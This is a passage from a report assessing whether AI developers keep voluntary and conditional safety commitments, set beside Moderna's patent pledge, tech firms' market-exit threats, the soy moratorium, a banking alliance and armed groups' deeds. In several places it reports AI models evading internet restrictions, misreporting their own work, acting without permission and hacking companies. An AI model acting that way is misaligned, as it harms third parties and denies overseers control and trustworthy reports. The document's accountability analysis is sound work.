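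Companies had to do less when two other triggers were reached. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks in 2025, and Google tested more often and sped up work on safeguards, as its framework allowed. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that its threshold for automated research had been met, but by then its policy required a delay only if rivals were far behind or careful.

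### Promises without a trigger

AI companies have also promised to publish documents by a certain date or to protect their models in stated ways, and their record of keeping these promises is mixed. Such promises are easier to check than a pledge to pause, because nobody has to decide whether a dangerous ability has appeared.

- Of the sixteen companies that agreed at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, METR's count that year included ten.
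- One of the ten, xAI, met the deadline only with a draft, which covered future models that it was not yet developing. It promised a final version within three months and took six. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and a model card followed in August.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first, short model card about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments.
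- OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling very capable AI, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI had disbanded the team by then.
- Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one set of required tests three days late.

The last of these hardly matters in itself, but outsiders know about it only because Anthropic told them. OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it promised is the most serious on the list. That promise was also the most expensive to keep, and only OpenAI's employees could see whether the company was keeping it.

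No Seoul signatory has publicly said that it reached the extreme case in which it promised not to develop or deploy a model. The ten frameworks therefore show that companies will put such a promise in writing, but not whether they would keep it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of promises of this kind. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the US government, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. The paper splits these into 30 yes-or-no questions that use the commitments' exact words. A company scored a point for each question if its own published documents showed that it had done what the question asked by the end of 2024.

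The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50%. These low scores are a concern for conditional commitments because Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds all call for better protection of model weights.

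A score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, although only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and companies have good reasons not to publish security details that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the zeros belong to companies that mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. They also could not tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of the promise.

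The study by Wang and colleagues also does not estimate how often companies would respond to a trigger. A conditional promise can fail in more ways, because the company may not declare the trigger or may rewrite the terms before acting. But a developer that announces a dangerous model attracts far more attention than one that neglects a line in a 2023 pledge. The study is better evidence about verification. The researchers had hundreds of documents and no secret test results to interpret, but for about half of the promises, they still could not establish whether companies had kept them. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as completion, and suggest a public report six months after signing.

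### Restraint that no trigger required

In 2026, AI developers made some of their biggest sacrifices by holding back when no published threshold required it. An earlier example is Anthropic's delay of the first Claude model, before safety frameworks existed. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months and that the company had been unsure how safe the new technology was.

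OpenAI gave two reasons for its two-week training pause: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Only the first reason falls outside its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI paused again, this time halting training of its most capable models after one of its agents used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to consult a public chatbot. The framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, but none of them requires a pause after an escape.

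A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model had regressed in two ways. It was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

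The decision is more impressive because OpenAI gave up a chance to catch up with Anthropic. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model for later versions. Customers would also have disliked a model that misreported its own work. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Safety and commercial interest both favored the decision, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when they conflict.

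Anthropic gave up more with Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev commentary hostile to the company, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Selected organisations could use it in the meantime. Anthropic's policy required a delay only for models past the automated-research threshold, which the company did not think Mythos had passed.

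Four months is the longest delay of a finished model in this record. Anthropic may have given up less than it seems, since it was short of computing capacity and could not have served every customer who wanted an expensive new model. The same commentary also reports that an unauthorised group gained access despite the restriction on the day Anthropic announced the model.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of the weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams working on model capabilities to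 alignment and similar projects. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

Anthropic disclosed the decision to delay in its prospectus on 26 October, two weeks before it told investors that it had reached its automated-research threshold. The threshold therefore can't have been the reason for the delay, even though the delay came soon after that announcement.

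### Can outsiders tell whether a delay is real?

The six-week delay is hard to verify because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see pretraining begin. The company also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A reader raised a stronger objection in the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), suggesting that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

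Suppose a developer normally leaves eight weeks between pretraining runs (the figure is invented). It could call six of those weeks a safety delay without changing its plans, and every date it gave would be correct. To rule this out, an outsider would need to see the schedule from before the decision to delay and a record of what the company's computers did during the delay.

Anthropic's prospectus is slight evidence that the delay was real. It says the company had recently chosen to delay a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus exposes a company to lawsuits. Even techtrenches.dev accepts that something was moved. Another reader in the same discussion thought a whistleblower would expose a sham. This is plausible because more than 100 people have changed jobs as a result of the decision. METR's staff inside Anthropic might also be able to compare the old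 schedule with the new one, if the company asked them to and let them publish what they found.

The share price is a poor guide to how large a loss investors expected from the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but investors had already been told about the delay in the prospectus five weeks earlier. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding it to its global ones.

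The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced at the same time is even harder to check, because staff may still use a new model during it for alignment, security and safety research. The company decides what counts as such research and what counts as work that makes later models more capable, and much research could be described as either. A published log of which projects used the model would let an evaluator check whether the company kept to the wait.

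Shelving a product is easier to observe, since customers can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale. But they have to rely on OpenAI to tell them why, and whether its staff are using the model.

### A limit that Anthropic kept under threat

In its February 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, which would have ended Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Transformer reported that if Anthropic did not agree by a Friday deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth might label it a supply-chain risk or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

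Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth then applied the label. The company went to court and kept both limits.

This was a restriction on customers, not a promise about a dangerous capability, but it had features that a pause pledge lacks. Both sides could see exactly when the limit applied, because a named customer asked Anthropic to drop it by a set time. If Anthropic had given way, the public would have known within hours. Anthropic also stood to lose a contract worth at most $200 million, but this was small compared with its revenue. The label was a bigger threat because it could drive away other companies that work for the military.

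The refusal is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument, made that same week, that pausing achieves little if others carry on. Here too, the Pentagon could turn to other developers, and it had just agreed to let xAI's Grok into classified systems. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, but he was still negotiating. Anthropic held its position anyway, so its leaders evidently don't always treat a rival's willingness to go ahead as decisive. They may have cared more about these two uses, or expected staff and customers to punish a public retreat.

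### How much the cases support

Four triggers are too few to give a reliable rate of follow-through. A simple estimate for small samples starts by treating every rate as equally likely, which gives (promises kept + 1) ÷ (cases + 2). If all four count as kept, the estimate is 5/6, or 83%. If the two partly unclear cases count as failures, it falls to 50%. If Anthropic's reworded promise also counts as a failure, it falls to 33%. The estimate depends more on how these three cases are classified than on what the companies are known to have done.

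The sample also leaves out any trigger that a company reached but did not notice or report. Developers have been slow to find or disclose other problems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google revealed in September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Anthropic discovered three similar break-ins by its own models only when it reviewed 141,000 past test runs. As far as anyone knows, these incidents did not cross either company's published thresholds, but finding and disclosing a missed threshold would depend on the same people and records.

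Within those limits, we can be fairly confident from these cases that OpenAI and Anthropic will add safeguards when they declare that a model has reached a threshold and can still release it soon afterwards. They did so every time, usually after interpreting the evidence cautiously. There is almost no evidence for predicting what xAI, Meta or Google would do.

The cases provide much less evidence about promises to stop. OpenAI's instruction to halt is the only one that came close to applying, and its wording let the company keep working on part of Astra. The longer periods of restraint, such as the four months with Mythos, show that leaders will sometimes accept a real loss, but the leaders chose when to hold back and for how long, and could have ended the restraint at any time. As of December 2026, no developer was publicly known to have kept a finished model off the market for months, while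 a rival sold something similar, because a published threshold required it.

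## How have other non-state actors kept conditional promises?

Drug companies, internet platforms, grain traders, banks and armed groups have made conditional promises for much longer than AI developers have. The most useful cases are those where outsiders can tell when the condition was met and what the organization did next.

### Moderna's patent pledge

On 8 October 2020 Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the pandemic. It also offered to license the patents for the period afterwards. The end of the pandemic would release Moderna from its promise, whereas meeting the condition in a pause pledge creates the obligation to pause. But Moderna didn't define the end of the pandemic or say who would decide when it had ended.

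Moderna's promise not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic cost the company little at first, because neither Europe nor the United States had yet authorised a COVID-19 vaccine. Stephen Hoge, the company's president, explained in Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Won’t Enforce Covid Vaccine Patents During Pandemic* (2020) that investors had started to notice that its patents might apply to rival vaccines. Doctors Without Borders objected the same day, in *Moderna's decision not to enforce COVID-19 vaccine patents during pandemic isn't enough* (2020), that other manufacturers would need know-how and technology as well as patents.

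By 2022 the promise was far more expensive to keep. Pfizer alone reported about $37.8 billion in revenue that year from Comirnaty, the vaccine it had developed with BioNTech. A 3% royalty (an invented figure) on those sales would have earned Moderna about $1.1 billion.

On 7 March 2022, Moderna (2022) issued what it called an update to its patent pledge, saying it would never enforce the patents against vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It argued that supply was "no longer a barrier to access" elsewhere, and said it expected other companies to respect its intellectual property there. That August it began suing Pfizer and BioNTech, eventually in six countries. *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer* (Klos, 2025) reports that Moderna sought damages only for sales after 8 March 2022, so it did not try to charge for the months before it changed the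 pledge.

In *Pfizer, Inc and BioNTech SE v Modernatx, Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards of the English High Court had to decide what the pledge meant. Moderna argued that the pandemic had ended in Britain by July 2021, when the country had more vaccine than it could use. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that it had lasted until 5 May 2023, when the World Health Organization's emergency committee advised that the international emergency was over. Richards rejected Moderna's date because a pandemic is worldwide and can't end one country at a time. He also found that the pledge gave readers no reliable way to tell when the pandemic had ended, though he would have chosen the later date if he had to pick one.

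Richards didn't have to choose, because he held that Moderna had been free to change its mind during the pandemic. The pledge ended with a standard paragraph about "forward-looking statements", which publicly traded American companies attach to announcements to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. It described such statements, including the one about patents, as "neither promises nor guarantees". Richards accepted that readers would see this as largely boilerplate, but thought they would still take it to mean that Moderna could withdraw.

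The pledge still had some legal force. Richards held that Pfizer and BioNTech had Moderna's consent to use the patents from 8 October 2020 until 7 March 2022. But there was no contract, because Moderna had made no offer, and the two companies had accepted none and given nothing in return. Moderna could therefore withdraw its consent without notice. Pfizer and BioNTech had also conceded that they did not rely on the pledge when they made their vaccine. Richards suggested that a manufacturer who wanted certainty could have asked Moderna for a contract.

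Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, had argued in the Petrie-Flom Center's *No Take Backs* (2022) that Moderna's patent pledge met every requirement for a binding commitment. In *Moderna’s U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024), he complained that the ruling had let Moderna out 14 months early because of boilerplate that almost certainly played no part in the company's original thinking. He also thought the pledge had probably affected Pfizer, because Pfizer would have priced its vaccine differently if it had expected to pay a royalty. He worried that other companies might now withdraw the patent pledges that industries from computing to agriculture depend on.

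Contreras is probably right about how most people understood the pledge in 2020. But anyone relying on a listed company's public promise, including an AI developer's, should now read the standard disclaimer beneath it.

Pfizer and BioNTech's later appeals in England concerned the patents, not the pledge. The Court of Appeal upheld one patent in August 2025, and the UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in December (*BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others*, 2025). Moderna's annual report still listed its suits in all six countries at the end of 2025 (Moderna, *Commitments and Contingencies*). American courts could read the pledge differently, but they may have less reason to rule on it, because the American patent board had by then found the challenged claims of two of Moderna's patents unpatentable (Crowell, *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna’s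 mRNA Patents Unpatentable*, 2025).

Moderna has since taken the opposite side in a similar dispute. When CureVac, which BioNTech had bought, sued Moderna over mRNA patents in 2026, Moderna accused CureVac of breaking a promise not to assert them, according to ip fray's *Moderna calls itself the “true innovator”* (2026).

### Threats to leave a market

Technology companies have often warned governments that they would withdraw a service if a law or an order went ahead. These are threats, so a government can avoid the withdrawal by giving way.

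| Company and country | Condition | Did it occur? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, China, 2010 | The government refuses to allow uncensored search | Yes | Moved its search service to Hong Kong |
| Google, Australia, 2021 | A law makes it pay publishers on terms it considers unworkable | No, after amendments and deals with publishers | None; search stayed |
| Facebook, Australia, 2021 | The same law passes | Not yet, when it acted | Blocked news for about a week |
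| Meta, Canada, 2023 | A similar law passes | Yes | Blocked news |
| Google, Canada, 2023 | The same law takes effect on terms it can't accept | No, after a settlement | None; news links stayed |
| WhatsApp and Signal, United Kingdom, 2023 | An order makes them weaken their encryption | No such order followed in 2023 | None; both stayed |
| Apple, United Kingdom, 2025 | An order demands access to encrypted backups | Yes, according to press reports | Withdrew the strongest encryption for backups |

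When Google launched a censored search engine in China in 2006, it set a loose condition. It promised to monitor new laws and restrictions and not to "hesitate to reconsider our approach to China" if it could not achieve its aims. On 12 January 2010, Google (2010) cited cyberattacks, the surveillance they had uncovered and tighter limits on speech, and announced that it would no longer censor its results. It would spend a few weeks discussing with the government whether it could legally run an unfiltered service. It recognised that ending censorship "may well mean" closing the search engine and possibly its offices in China (quoted in Third Bit's *Google and China*, 2010).

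Google (2010) reported on 22 March that Chinese officials had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement. That day, ten weeks after its announcement, the company began sending mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. The move angered Beijing and put Google's future in the world's biggest online market at risk, according to *Google stops China censorship, Beijing condemns move* (2010).

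The response was within Google's control. Google spokesman Peter Barron told Index on Censorship that the Hong Kong servers were not subject to Chinese censorship law. China could not make Google censor the site, although it could still block it.

Google therefore kept its promise to stop censoring. It left its research staff and advertising sales teams in China, according to Deccan Herald's *Google moves Chinese site to Hong Kong, stops censoring results*. Human Rights Watch's *China Google Decision Shows Government Intransigence* (2010) described the January announcement as a readiness to withdraw from China unless Google could run its search engine without censorship. But Google had said only that it might have to close its offices, so keeping them open broke no promise. Analysts at the time estimated that China provided only one or two percent of Google's revenue, though Google was giving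 up potentially large future revenue there. The decision didn't bind later managers. In 2018 reporters revealed that Google had been developing a censored search engine for China, which it abandoned after staff protests.

Facebook (now Meta) warned in September 2020 that it would stop Australians from sharing news if Parliament passed a draft law requiring platforms to bargain with publishers. It did so on 18 February 2021, a week before the law passed. It also blocked pages belonging to health departments, charities and emergency services, but said it had blocked those pages by mistake. Facebook used the news block as a bargaining tool, and restored news within days of the government agreeing to amendments that made it easier for a platform to escape the law by striking its own deals with publishers.

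Canada's government didn't give Meta what it wanted. The Online News Act became law on 22 June 2023, and Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram on 1 August, before the new duties took effect. Meta kept the block during that summer's wildfires, despite the prime minister's criticism, and still had it in place two years later. Blocking news probably saved Meta money. The law applied only to platforms that carried news, and Canada's budget watchdog had estimated that platforms would have to pay publishers about C$329 million a year in total. Reuters reported data in August 2023 showing no noticeable fall in Canadians' use of Facebook.

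Google had more to lose from removing news, because people expect a search engine to find it. The company had also threatened to remove links to Canadian news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year and kept the links.

Signal and WhatsApp were clearer about refusing to weaken their encryption for Britain than about what would make them leave. In February 2023, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, told the BBC that the messaging service "would absolutely, 100% walk" if the Online Safety Bill forced it to weaken its encryption. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said it would refuse to comply and accept being blocked in Britain, where it had about 2% of its users. That September, a minister told the House of Lords that the regulator would order services to scan messages only where this was technically feasible. Parliament passed the bill with the power to order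 scanning still in it, and both services stayed. Neither broke its word, because they had threatened to leave over an order to weaken their encryption, not over the passage of the bill.

In 2024 Apple told Parliament that British surveillance law could force it to withdraw security features rather than build a way round them. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering its most secure backup option to new British users, though it continued to sell phones and run iMessage in Britain.

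In all four cases where a company acted, it withdrew something that brought in little of its revenue, and it used systems it already controlled. For Meta and Google in China, the trigger was also a public decision by someone else, so the company couldn't quietly conclude that it hadn't happened. The more expensive threats, such as removing Google's search engine from Australia or WhatsApp from Britain, were never tested, so we can't tell whether they were bluffs.

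A pledge to pause AI development has only one of these advantages: the company controls the response. Meta's conduct in Canada is especially weak evidence that it would keep such a pledge, because carrying out its threat there was probably also the cheaper choice.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In July 2006 the main companies that buy and export Brazilian soy agreed not to buy any grown on Amazon land cleared after that month. Greenpeace had linked soy to deforestation, and McDonald's and other large customers had pressed the traders to act. The pact was supposed to last two years, but the companies kept renewing it and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. They also moved the cut-off date to July 2008, in line with Brazil's forest law.

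The condition applied every time a farmer offered soy for sale. A working group of traders and environmental organisations, later joined by the government, used satellite images to find fields planted on newly cleared land, and the traders had to refuse soy from those farms. The traders could afford this because farmers could expand onto pasture that ranchers had already cleared.

Holly Gibbs and colleagues reported in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (2015) that nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Brazilian Amazon had replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the share was about 1%. But these figures don't show how much of the drop the moratorium caused, because the government was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly.

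In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (2020), Robert Heilmayr and colleagues tried to separate the moratorium's effect from that of stricter enforcement. They compared land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, in the Amazon and the neighbouring savannah, before and after the moratorium began. Stricter enforcement should have affected both kinds of land in the Amazon, while the moratorium should mainly have affected land where soy could grow. They estimated that the moratorium prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation between 2006 and 2016, plus or minus 9,000. Even the lower figure is a large effect for a voluntary promise, though the public monitoring system helped make it possible.

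The traders kept the moratorium for more than 19 years, until Brazilian authorities made it expensive to keep. In 2024 Mato Grosso, which grows more soy than any other Brazilian state, passed a law denying tax benefits to companies that join agreements stricter than Brazilian law. In August 2025 officials at Brazil's competition authority ordered the moratorium suspended as a possible cartel, but courts and the authority then delayed the order. The state's tax law took effect in January 2026, and that month ABIOVE, the association representing the largest traders, announced that its members were withdrawing.

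Some traders said they would keep their own deforestation policies, but buyers lost the common rule and the shared list of farms to avoid. An outside judge and visible violations had made the traders' promise credible while responding to violations was cheap, but they didn't help once the traders could save money by openly leaving the agreement.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks had a weaker arrangement, the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in April 2021 with 43 members and grew to more than 140. Members promised to bring emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets, usually for 2030, within 18 months of joining. The promise had a deadline instead of a trigger, like the corporate emissions targets that expired in 2020. Each bank chose its own targets and reported its own progress.

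The promise doesn't seem to have changed lending much even before members left. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that member banks had not cut lending to their targeted sectors any more than other banks had, and found little sign that members had pushed borrowers to decarbonise.

Republican state officials in the United States accused the alliance of breaking antitrust law and boycotting fossil fuel companies. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, and by 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration, the other five of the six largest American banks had followed. Canadian and Japanese banks left next. In April the remaining members dropped the requirement to align their lending with a 1.5°C limit on warming, but HSBC, UBS and Barclays still left that summer. The alliance closed in October 2025.

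Many of the banks that left said they would keep their own climate targets, but Wells Fargo dropped its target for the emissions it finances within three months of leaving. The banks also left close together, which suggests that each departure made the next easier to justify. The standards body that AI developers are planning could lose members in the same way if it stays voluntary.

The soy moratorium and the banking alliance both ended after officials began to treat membership as anti-competitive. Before then, deforestation had fallen under the moratorium, which required traders to refuse particular purchases that outsiders could check. Researchers found almost no effect from the alliance, which required banks to describe how they would reach a distant goal. Two cases can't prove that this difference in design was the cause, since refusing soy from a few farms was also far easier than giving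 up loans to oil companies.

### Armed groups and Geneva Call

Armed groups can't sign treaties such as the ban on anti-personnel mines, which are open only to states. Since 2000, Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has offered them a substitute called a Deed of Commitment. The first deed bans anti-personnel mines, and more than 50 groups have signed it. Later ones cover children, sexual violence, health care and food. Each group's leaders sign the deed along with Geneva Call, and the government of the canton of Geneva keeps it.

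Most of these promises have no trigger and apply all the time. They are tested whenever a commander could gain a military advantage by breaking one. Groups that sign the mine deed agree to report on what they have done, to let Geneva Call and other independent organisations check, and to accept that Geneva Call may publicise violations. Geneva Call can't fine anyone, and it can visit only if the group lets it in, the government allows the travel, and the fighting doesn't prevent it.

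The best evidence of compliance comes from the destruction of stockpiles, because outsiders can watch it. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed a mine ban pledge in 2005 and had destroyed about 20,500 mines in public by January 2019. A ceasefire was in force during that time, so giving up the mines was a relatively small sacrifice. When fighting resumed in November 2020, the group could no longer use those mines.

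It can be hard to find out who laid a particular mine. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) signed a deed renouncing anti-personnel mines in 2006. In May 2009 a mine killed several Turkish soldiers near Çukurca, and the army blamed the PKK, which denied responsibility. Leaked recordings later suggested that Turkish forces had laid the mine themselves, and prosecutors charged a Turkish general. Investigators who relied on the army's first account would have recorded a breach that probably never happened.

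The record on child soldiers is worse. The People's Protection Units (YPG), a Kurdish force in Syria, signed the deed on children in July 2014, soon after demobilising 149 of them. It was then fighting the Islamic State group and needed recruits. Human Rights Watch reported a year later that the YPG was still using children, and the United Nations verified 224 cases of recruitment by the YPG and its women's units in 2017, almost five times as many as the year before. In 2019 the wider force it belonged to signed a further plan with the United Nations to stop using children. The promise may have reduced the number of children who fought, but the group didn't keep it in full when it needed fighters.

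Geneva Call has generally described compliance with the mine deed as good, but it depends on signatories for access and has no comparable record for groups that refused to sign. Hyeran Jo, in *Compliant Rebels* (2015), argued that groups are more likely to respect the laws of war if they want recognition from governments and the public. Tanisha Fazal and Margarita Konaev (2019) found that groups seeking a state of their own were more likely to sign the mine deed. Such a group may comply because it wants recognition, and might have avoided mines even if it had not signed.

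### Why famous promises are not a sample

Signing is one source of selection bias in these cases. Another is that journalists and researchers are more likely to notice a promise when somebody breaks it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies make 100 promises and keep 80, and that the public hears about 10% of the kept promises and 90% of the broken ones. People will then know of 8 kept promises and 18 broken ones, and will conclude that companies keep only 31% of their promises.

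The evidence on threats is distorted in the other direction. When a government gives way, nobody learns whether the company would have left. The table also covers only cases that made international news, and many smaller companies must have threatened to leave a country and then quietly stayed.

Choosing promises whose conditions can be dated also biases the sample. It leaves out promises so vague that nobody can tell whether they were due, and those are probably kept less often than promises with clear triggers, such as the passage of a law. The share of these cases that ended well is therefore not a useful estimate of the chance that an AI developer will keep a pledge to pause. To estimate that chance, researchers would have to list every promise of a given kind when it was made and follow them all, as Jiang and colleagues did with emissions targets.
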